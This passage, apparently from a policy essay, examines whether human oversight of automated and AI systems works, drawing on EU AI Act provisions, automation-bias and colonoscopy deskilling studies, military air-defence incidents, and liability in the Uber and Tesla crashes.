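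Green found two flaws in this approach. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. The policies also make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, because having a human involved reassures the public without changing the algorithm.

He proposes "institutional oversight" instead, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that the planned human oversight works. Second, the public could review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after a democratic process approved it. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, and a failed test would be a reason not to deploy the system.

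This resembles the FDA's human factors validation of infusion pumps. For the benefits office, it would mean planting wrong scores in files that real case workers review at their normal pace of forty a day.

A small town may not be able to afford such a trial, and staff who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. A test before deployment also cannot show whether their attention will fade after the system has worked reliably for months. These problems are reasons for offices to share tests and repeat them regularly, but they do not justify assuming that oversight works.

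Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has made clear what it requires. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes further than Green and argues that there is no evidence that human oversight works. That claim is too strong given the Pennsylvania results, although those came from one hotline whose staff had good independent information.

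In an experiment reported in 2025, the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals correct biased AI recommendations. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI designed to be fair.

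The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, but their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

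In this experiment, choosing a fairer AI reduced gender bias more than asking people to supervise an unfair one. An experiment cannot fully reproduce the consequences of a real hiring decision, and people in a real bank might take more or less care. But participants were free to reject the advice, so a lack of power does not easily explain the result. Bias is also hard to see in a single recommendation, because a rejected woman may look like a slightly weaker candidate until someone compares many cases. The interviews suggest that intentions were also part of the problem, and this is the condition Article 14 hardly addresses.

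### Why automation bias is hard to prove

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to print a notice. They argue that a notice would not be enough, because the article also requires oversight to be effective. If awareness is meant to reduce the bias, evidence that the bias occurred could count against the provider.

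Such evidence is hard to get, because one wrong decision does not prove automation bias. A case worker who refuses a valid claim with a fraud score of 91 may have deferred to the score or misjudged the file independently.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. If staff refuse 60% of a set of valid claims when the files show a false high score, and 20% of the same claims when the files show no score, the score accounts for the 40-percentage-point difference. But Laux and Ruschemeier expect recreating an office's working conditions for a court case would usually cost too much. They think expert testimony is the only workable method for now. An expert could examine the instructions staff received and the times in the log. If the log shows that someone refused a claim eight seconds after opening a thirty-page file, the expert can reasonably infer that they did not read the file.

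To find that a decision was biased, a court also needs to know what the right decision would have been. In a hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider considers its program fair if it selects each group at a rate at least 80% of that for the most successful group. The program invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the program fails the test. But one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer might reasonably see no unfairness. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such thresholds, so the provider, the overseer and a judge could each reach a different answer.

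The duty could also lead providers to overcorrect. Article 14 mentions the danger of relying on a system too much but not of relying on it too little, so a provider can protect itself by encouraging overseers to reject its system's advice. The extra errors would then harm the deployer and the people it serves.

A provider can exempt a system in a listed field such as education or credit from the duty by deciding for itself that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support human decisions can in practice determine them because of automation bias, and that no authority checks the provider's assessment before the system goes on sale.

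They recommend that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. Ideally, they would have each oversight arrangement tested, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would demand this of every high-risk system. The August draft's clause on testing suggests that its drafters may be willing to require at least some of this. Regular tests with planted errors would also give a court better evidence than an expert's reconstruction, because the office would have measured its staff's performance before the dispute began.

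### Putting oversight on paper

To show that its oversight works, an organisation first has to describe it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework and a template for doing so. It separates the task layer, where people and AI do the work, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. In a hospital, the task layer might be a radiologist looking for bleeding in brain scans with an AI's help. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist might audit the diagnoses while a safety officer watches for a decline in the AI's performance.

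The oversight layer can have three levels, which Gaube and colleagues call real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. The table applies them to the benefits office.

| Level | Who might do it | What they monitor | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The case worker | One claim and its score | The decision on that claim |
| Systemic | An analyst | Scores and outcomes over several months | The program, or the way staff use it |
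| Compliance | A legal officer | Complaints, and refusal rates for different groups | Whether the office may go on using the program |

These levels matter because some errors are very hard to notice when handling individual claims. Suppose the program wrongly flags 6% of immigrants' claims and 3% of everyone else's. A case worker who handles five claims from immigrants a day will see a wrongly flagged one about every three days, and is unlikely to notice that this is twice the rate for everyone else. An analyst with a year of records could find the difference in an afternoon.

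A document can also create false confidence. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without enabling them to do so, and a chart of names and job titles can hide this. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so the record should include results as well as roles. For example, the office might note that staff caught 31 of 50 planted errors in March and wrongly overrode 12 of 600 correct scores. If all errors count equally, review at those rates prevents more errors than it introduces as long as the program is wrong in more than about 3% of cases.

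## Training, licensing and the loss of skill

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, but it sets no test for any of these. Pilots and nuclear plant operators do have to pass tests, and the rules in both fields deal separately with knowledge of the system, skill at the underlying task, and authority within the organisation.

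Knowledge of the system means knowing what it does, how it fails and what its displays mean. Skill at the underlying task lets a person judge the system's output and do the work when it stops. Authority means being able to overrule the system without asking permission. A person can have one of these without another. A radiologist may read scans well but not know which tumours the hospital's new program tends to miss, while an engineer who built the program may know this but be unable to read a scan. A trainee with both the knowledge and the skill may not dare to overrule a program that the head of department chose.

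### What licences cover

A pilot needs a type rating as well as a licence to fly an airliner. The rating covers one model, or a family of closely related models, and involves a course on the aircraft's systems and a flying test. A nuclear operator's licence is also tied to a particular plant. The table compares US rules for these two jobs with what drivers and office workers face.

| | Knowledge of the system | Skill at the underlying task | Authority |
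|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | Type rating | Regular simulator checks, usually every six or twelve months | The captain has the final say over the flight |
| Nuclear operator | Written exam on the plant, repeated at least every two years | Operating test every year | Only licensed operators may work the reactor's controls, and a senior one may approve breaking licence conditions in an emergency |
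| Driver with partial automation | None required | One driving test, often decades earlier | Can take over at any time |
| Office worker using AI | In the EU, the employer must support "AI literacy" | Whatever the employer asks for | Whatever the employer allows, until the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply |

Pilots and nuclear operators also have to keep practising to stay qualified. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. A nuclear operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before working alone again.

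A licence is evidence of competence only in what its syllabus covers. The pilots of Asiana 214, for example, held type ratings for the Boeing 777 despite the gap in their autothrottle training.

Drivers get far less preparation. Kahn and colleagues report that many people get driver assistance because it comes with their new car, and learn what it does by using it. In the studies they cite, drivers could misunderstand or misuse a system after only a few encounters. People who had first used a more capable system also tended to carry their trust over to other, possibly weaker ones.

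But knowledge alone would not solve the problem. In 2016 Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot and wrote in an email that he had driven past exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He acknowledged that this was not a recommended use.

### Losing a skill and never having learned it

Skill loss, or deskilling, means that someone who could once do a task unaided does it less well after relying on automation. This differs from never having learned the task. A radiologist who trained before the hypothetical chest X-ray program arrived may lose some of her ability to spot small tumours, while a colleague who trained with the program from his first day may never acquire that ability. Refresher sessions might restore her skill, but he needs to train without the program for a time. Comparing his test results from before and after the hospital bought an upgrade would not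 expose the gap, because he had no unaided skill to lose.

People may also keep a skill but try less hard because they expect the machine to help. If so, their performance could recover soon after the machine is removed.

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators' skills would fade without use, and experiments with pilots partly support this. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The study compared different groups rather than following the same pilots over time, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

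Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand, even though they seldom did so. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A regulator who checked only whether pilots could hold a steady course would miss these problems.

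Accidents rarely show whether someone lost a skill or never learned it. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, so they may have made errors there because they had never learned how.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist uses a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

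Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a separate trial, the centres switched the system on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the AI.

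The detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 endoscopists had already learned the skill. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

It is less clear that the AI caused the fall. The study used existing records and had no comparison group of centres without AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after statistical adjustment for age and sex, but the records did not give the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

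The workload also increased. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

AI-assisted examinations had a detection rate of 25.3%, also lower than the unaided rate before the AI was introduced. The doctors' skills may have declined too much for the AI to make up the difference, or something else, such as haste or a different mix of patients, may have lowered both later rates. After adjustment, the gap between the AI-assisted rate and the earlier unaided rate was no longer statistically significant.

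Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. This has some support from an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when an AI was marking growths for them. Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades.

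The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). These growths matter most for preventing cancer, but they were rare, so the study could have missed a real change.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating skill instead of losing it. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might spend more time making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as generating a hypothesis, not proving one.

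If the hypothesis is right, trials of the AI itself may also exaggerate its benefit. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. But if the doctors in those trials used AI with some patients and not with others, their unaided work may have become worse than usual, which would have widened the difference.

### Later studies from Norway and Japan

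*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Two larger studies have not reproduced the result, although neither used exactly the same design.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 mm or more.

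| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients in the inexperienced group. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had many months to improve on their own, which could have hidden some skill loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

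Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Exposure to AI may therefore reduce attention for a while without damaging skill.

That explanation fits less well with results from a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analysed 4,712 examinations in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) and found no decline over time in the rooms without AI.

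*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter, identifies a different concern in the Japanese data. In the rooms without AI, doctors found significantly more large adenomas and detected invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so the difference might partly reflect which patients went to which room. Either way, a doctor's overall detection rate could stay the same while their ability to find dangerous growths changed.

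There is little evidence on whether people who train with AI ever learn to work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI to those who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained group did better on later quality measures, but the study included only six endoscopists, so the difference could easily come from the individuals rather than their training.

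The evidence so far suggests that using AI may make experienced doctors less attentive when it is switched off, but does not show that they lose the skill permanently.

### Patriot and AEGIS

Individual skill is only part of the problem, because organisations decide how people train and when they may overrule a machine. Two air defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS, are a useful comparison. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help identify them and guide missiles to shoot them down. Both can leave each firing decision to the crew, or fire automatically unless someone stops them.

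The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, since crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the system's operating philosophy, displays and software. Critics also said training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

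In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense, much of the Patriot's software came from an earlier system built to stop nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere. Almost everything on radar at that height would be hostile, so the software was biased towards shooting, which neither the crews nor their leaders understood.

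After the Tornado shootdown, the Army tried to put people back in control by keeping the launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode so that it could keep tracking threats. When a false report of an incoming missile appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready", intending crews to prepare to fire. Once ready, the launchers received the computer's pending command and fired at the F-18. The commander had the authority to stop the launch but did not know that his order would cause it.

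Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target. The Army psychologist John Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He also argued that crews need more expertise as automation increases. The Army has since improved its training, but Hawley does not think it has improved enough.

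The Navy relied more on people. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft on AEGIS, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Yet on 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. AEGIS correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

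The two cases show that similar machines can fail in different ways under different organisations, and that giving people the final decision does not prevent disasters. A better-informed crew might have questioned the machine's output in 2003, while the 1988 crew would have done better to trust the output they had.

The Patriot and AEGIS incidents cannot show which approach to training is safer. Two of Patriot's 11 launches hit friendly aircraft, but it would be more useful to know how many friendly aircraft the crews tracked without firing. Nobody has a comparable figure for AEGIS. The incidents were also 15 years apart and involved different threats and different kinds of stress. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote on Navy training dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so it may not describe the training that crew received. A fairer test would give crews with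 different training the same simulator exercises, with both false tracks and correct but surprising ones.

### What the remedies cost

Regular practice without automation is an obvious remedy. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling sessions with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and keeping separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Since 2013, the FAA has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions.

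Practice on real patients has a price if the AI helps them. Let *q* be the share of examinations that a hospital sets aside for practice, and *b* the detection rate that patients lose when the AI is off. Let *u* be the share of examinations in which the AI is unavailable because of a fault, and *d* the fall in unaided detection that practice prevents. Practice improves overall detection only if

*u* · *d* > *q* · *b*

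If *q* is 5%, *b* is 8.1 percentage points (from the randomised trials) and *d* is 6 points (from the Polish study), the AI would have to be unavailable for almost 7% of examinations, or about one working day in fifteen, before practice did more good than harm. A hospital with a more reliable system would do better to use a simulator.

This calculation assumes that unaided skill does not matter while the AI is running. If skilled doctors also catch what the AI misses, practice is worth more. Practising without the AI may also give up less benefit than the trials imply, since the AI did not significantly benefit experienced doctors in Norway. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI nearly half the time, so if the fall there was real, switching the AI off some of the time did not prevent it. Practice sessions probably need feedback on what the doctor missed.

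Rotation moves people between supervising a machine and doing the work themselves. An airline could move long-haul pilots to short flights for part of the year so that they make more landings, but they might need a second type rating. Kahn and colleagues note that cross-training is so expensive that some airlines may prefer to run only one type of aircraft. In an office, rotation means keeping enough work for people to do by hand, which reduces the savings that justified the automation.

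Kahn and colleagues also recommend qualification standards for how well users understand a system. A carmaker could require drivers to pass a short test on a system's limits before it unlocks hands-free driving, and again after a major update. The test would cost little per driver and could correct some false beliefs. The McNeill episode suggests it would do less for people who know the limits and ignore them. Testing how people behave, as airlines do in simulators, is more informative but too expensive to do for every driver. A licence also limits who can do a job, so an employer may struggle to replace staff who leave.

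### The EU's weaker duty on AI literacy

The EU's general training duty covers nearly all workplace AI, not only high-risk systems. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced this requirement in July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of their staff's experience and of where and on whom they will use the AI. Under the new text, they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

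According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms especially. That is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but the same wording covers the benefits office. The office could probably comply by offering a good online course, even if nobody could explain a fraud score afterwards. It will face the stricter duty to assign competent overseers only once the rules for high-risk systems apply.

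Literacy in this sense mostly means knowing about the system. It does not cover whether a case worker can still assess a claim without a score, or is allowed to ignore one. Even good courses have limits, since planted errors still misled the physicians trained in AI in the Pakistani trial.

### Skills that people can give up

Some skills are not worth keeping. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. They do this because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots are to stay "out of the loop" while watching the launch closely. Practising manual launches to preserve the skill would be dangerous and pointless.

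Whether people can safely give up a skill depends on what happens when the machine fails. If a hospital's AI for detecting growths during colonoscopies stops working, the hospital could postpone routine procedures until it is repaired, so it wouldn't need doctors' unaided skill to cover the outage. It would still need that skill if it relied on doctors to notice growths that a working AI had missed. A regulator can therefore start with the human responses that the safety case assumes. The skills behind those responses need regular practice and testing, and a manufacturer or employer who wants to stop paying for that should first show that the system is safe without the response.

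## Who answers when shared control fails

When a person does not give the response a system depends on and someone dies, people ask who was responsible. "Responsible" can mean four different things, and a different party can be responsible in each sense.

Suppose a nurse sets an infusion pump to deliver 10 millilitres an hour, a software fault makes it deliver 100, and the patient dies. The nurse's action and the fault both helped cause the death. But the nurse is not to blame, because a careful nurse would have done the same. The manufacturer may be legally liable to pay compensation, even if its engineers took every reasonable care. The hospital has to explain to the family what happened, whether or not it did anything wrong.

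After an accident, people can easily go from identifying a cause to assigning blame. They first accuse whoever last touched the controls, because that person is the most visible cause.

### The moral crumple zone

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

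One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline attributing it primarily to human error. But a misleading reading had prompted the operators' mistakes, and managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. After Air France 447 crashed, a typical news report led with the pilots' confusion and mentioned only further down that Airbus knew ice could block the speed probes and had begun replacing them.

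Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is formally the only part of the system that has malfunctioned.

Operators do not always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A moral crumple zone is more likely to form in the first days after a well-publicised accident.

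Elish was writing about public perceptions more than court judgments. The definition excludes operators who had real control and misused it. Whether a case fits depends on how much control the person had and whether they took more of the blame than that control justifies.

### The argument from the last chance

The case for holding the operator responsible has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever had the last chance to prevent a harm should answer for it.
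2. The operator had the last chance.
3. So the operator should answer for it.

The first premise has some support in law. In 1842 an English court held a wagon driver liable for running over a donkey that its owner had carelessly left in the road with its front feet tied, because the driver could still have avoided it. This "last clear chance" rule gives the person closest to the danger a strong reason to act. But most courts have since replaced it with rules that divide fault, because several people may each have had a chance to prevent the same harm. For example, an engineer who could have fixed a confusing display a year earlier also had a chance to prevent the accident, and had far more time to think about it. Even if the premise is true, it doesn't show that the operator alone should answer.

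The second premise depends on what "had the chance" means. In a weak sense, operators had the chance if moving a hand or foot would have prevented the harm. In a stronger sense, they had it only if they could also have noticed the danger, understood it and acted in time. Blame is fair only in the stronger sense, because people shouldn't be condemned for failing where most careful people would have failed.

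Inattention alone does not settle who is responsible for a failure. Even motivated people cannot watch an uneventful process well for a whole shift, so an employer who requires this has taken away part of their chance to catch a problem. Someone who picks up a phone instead of watching has given up that chance by choice. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly argues that officials who review AI output may be responsible on paper while time pressure and productivity targets make real scrutiny unrealistic.

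A practical test is to ask whether other careful, trained people would have prevented the accident with the same display, working hours and few seconds to act. If nearly all of them would have, the operator had the chance to prevent it. If many would have failed, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the job.

### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down until just before the impact. As Elish recounts, the city's police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

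The NTSB's final report in 2019 was more critical of Uber. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. It had also programmed the software to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid needless stops. Some months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of its drivers.

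The NTSB still found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against their complacency.

In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The company had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so it did not have to defend its decisions at trial. Uber's rules had forbidden drivers to use phones. The safety driver's lawyers said she had been listening to a television programme, not watching it. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the court gave her three years' supervised probation.

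The idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits this case. According to the NTSB's findings, the safety driver had a real chance to prevent the death but missed it because she was looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But she was the only person the courts punished, although Uber had removed other safeguards and left her alone with a monotonous task. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars, kept the Volvo's braking on and began monitoring drivers in real time. It could have taken at least the first two steps before the crash.

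### The Florida verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured Dillon Angulo. The Tesla's driver had dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* adds that he had used the accelerator to exceed the 45 mph limit, and that Tesla's instructions warned against using Autopilot on that kind of road.

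The car let him switch Autopilot on there anyway. It monitored his attention by measuring the force on the steering wheel, and if he ignored its warnings, it locked him out of Autopilot. But he could clear the lockout by shifting into park and back into drive. The car had locked him out 23 times in the three months he had owned it, including once on the fatal trip.

In August 2025 a jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla owes $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation. Dividing the sum by Tesla's share of the fault gives the total loss:

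$42.6 million ÷ 0.33 = about $129 million

The driver had already settled with the victims. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a company's conduct.

A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla in the case, lists the company's appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three state attorneys general asked for the judgment to be reversed or, failing that, for the punitive damages to be limited to three times the compensation, or about $128 million.

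In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) called the driver the "sole cause" of the injuries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues more carefully in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The victims' lawyers said the car should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not customary in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by what was known when the company made it. Braking for objects beside the road would also cause more false stops. The Chamber also argues that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for lacking three others.

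The point about braking is reasonable, and Ford gave a similar reason for its design. But since 2017 General Motors had sold a system that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to watch the driver, so two of the three features were feasible. A longer lockout would have required no new hardware. One of the victims' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla dismissed this as speculation, and nobody can be certain, since a driver might reach for a dropped phone in any car.

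The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. However, a company with the smaller share of the fault may still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, and it is up to the appeals court to decide whether Tesla did.

The jury's split does not fit the moral crumple zone, because the driver had control and misused it, and putting most of the blame on him did not shield the company. He would have been much closer to a moral crumple zone if the jury had accepted that he was the sole cause.

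### The Texas crash

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight through a junction in Katy, Texas, and hit a house at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The crash killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside the house. The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving, and NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms this. But data from the car showed he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

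The driver said he had changed the music and then "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). He denied having felt ill, and had no alcohol or common street drugs in his system. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that investigators found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, and Avila's family sued both him and Tesla. As of mid-July, he had not entered a plea, and the NTSB had not determined the crash's probable cause.

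On this evidence, the driver was not a moral crumple zone. He set the speed with his foot. The car had not left him with an emergency that required quick reactions, and he could have prevented the crash by leaving the pedal alone. If he pressed it deliberately, he deserves the blame, and the case shows that operators are not always victims of bad design.

If he lost consciousness without warning and his foot pushed the pedal down, he caused the death but may not be to blame. The pedal data alone is not enough to tell which happened. An accidental press would also raise the design question of whether a car should obey the accelerator when its camera detects an unconscious driver. Ignoring the pedal would be a hard limit like those in Airbus cockpits, and a false reading could stop an alert driver from accelerating out of danger.

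The company was also the first to explain the crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that three days afterwards, Tesla's head of AI said the driver had floored the accelerator and still had it pressed after the impact. The NTSB's preliminary findings, published more than three weeks later, supported Tesla's account of the pedal. But according to Marquette Law School, there were suggestions at the Florida trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash in that case. A company should therefore have to hand over its data whether or not it seems to be at fault.

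### Immunity for the user in Britain

In Florida and Texas, the person at the wheel was legally the driver throughout. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes this for cars the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally without a person monitoring them. The government aims to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

While the system drives, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. The immunity covers only criminal offences. Under an earlier Act of 2018, the insurer must compensate victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was liable, such as the manufacturer.

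The immunity ends when the user takes control, or when the time allowed by a takeover request runs out. After that, the law treats the user as the driver even if they have not taken control. The car must still be able to deal safely with a user who fails to respond.

An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. It must ensure the car still meets the required standard after the sale and give regulators safety information. Regulators can fine it, order it to make changes, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Hiding or falsifying safety information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies. The Act therefore separates the duty to explain from blame for any particular crash.

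This gives companies a good reason to improve the automation, because they cannot blame an inattentive user when the car hits something. They have less reason to design the takeover request well. Responsibility passes to the user when the time to respond runs out, so a company could benefit from issuing requests too readily or allowing too little time. A regulator can counter this by counting the requests and testing how many ordinary users respond in time.

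Drivers using partial driving automation get no immunity. A company could therefore keep the driver responsible by never applying for authorisation, even if its system does nearly all the driving. The Act limits the appeal of this strategy by banning marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive instead works through compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

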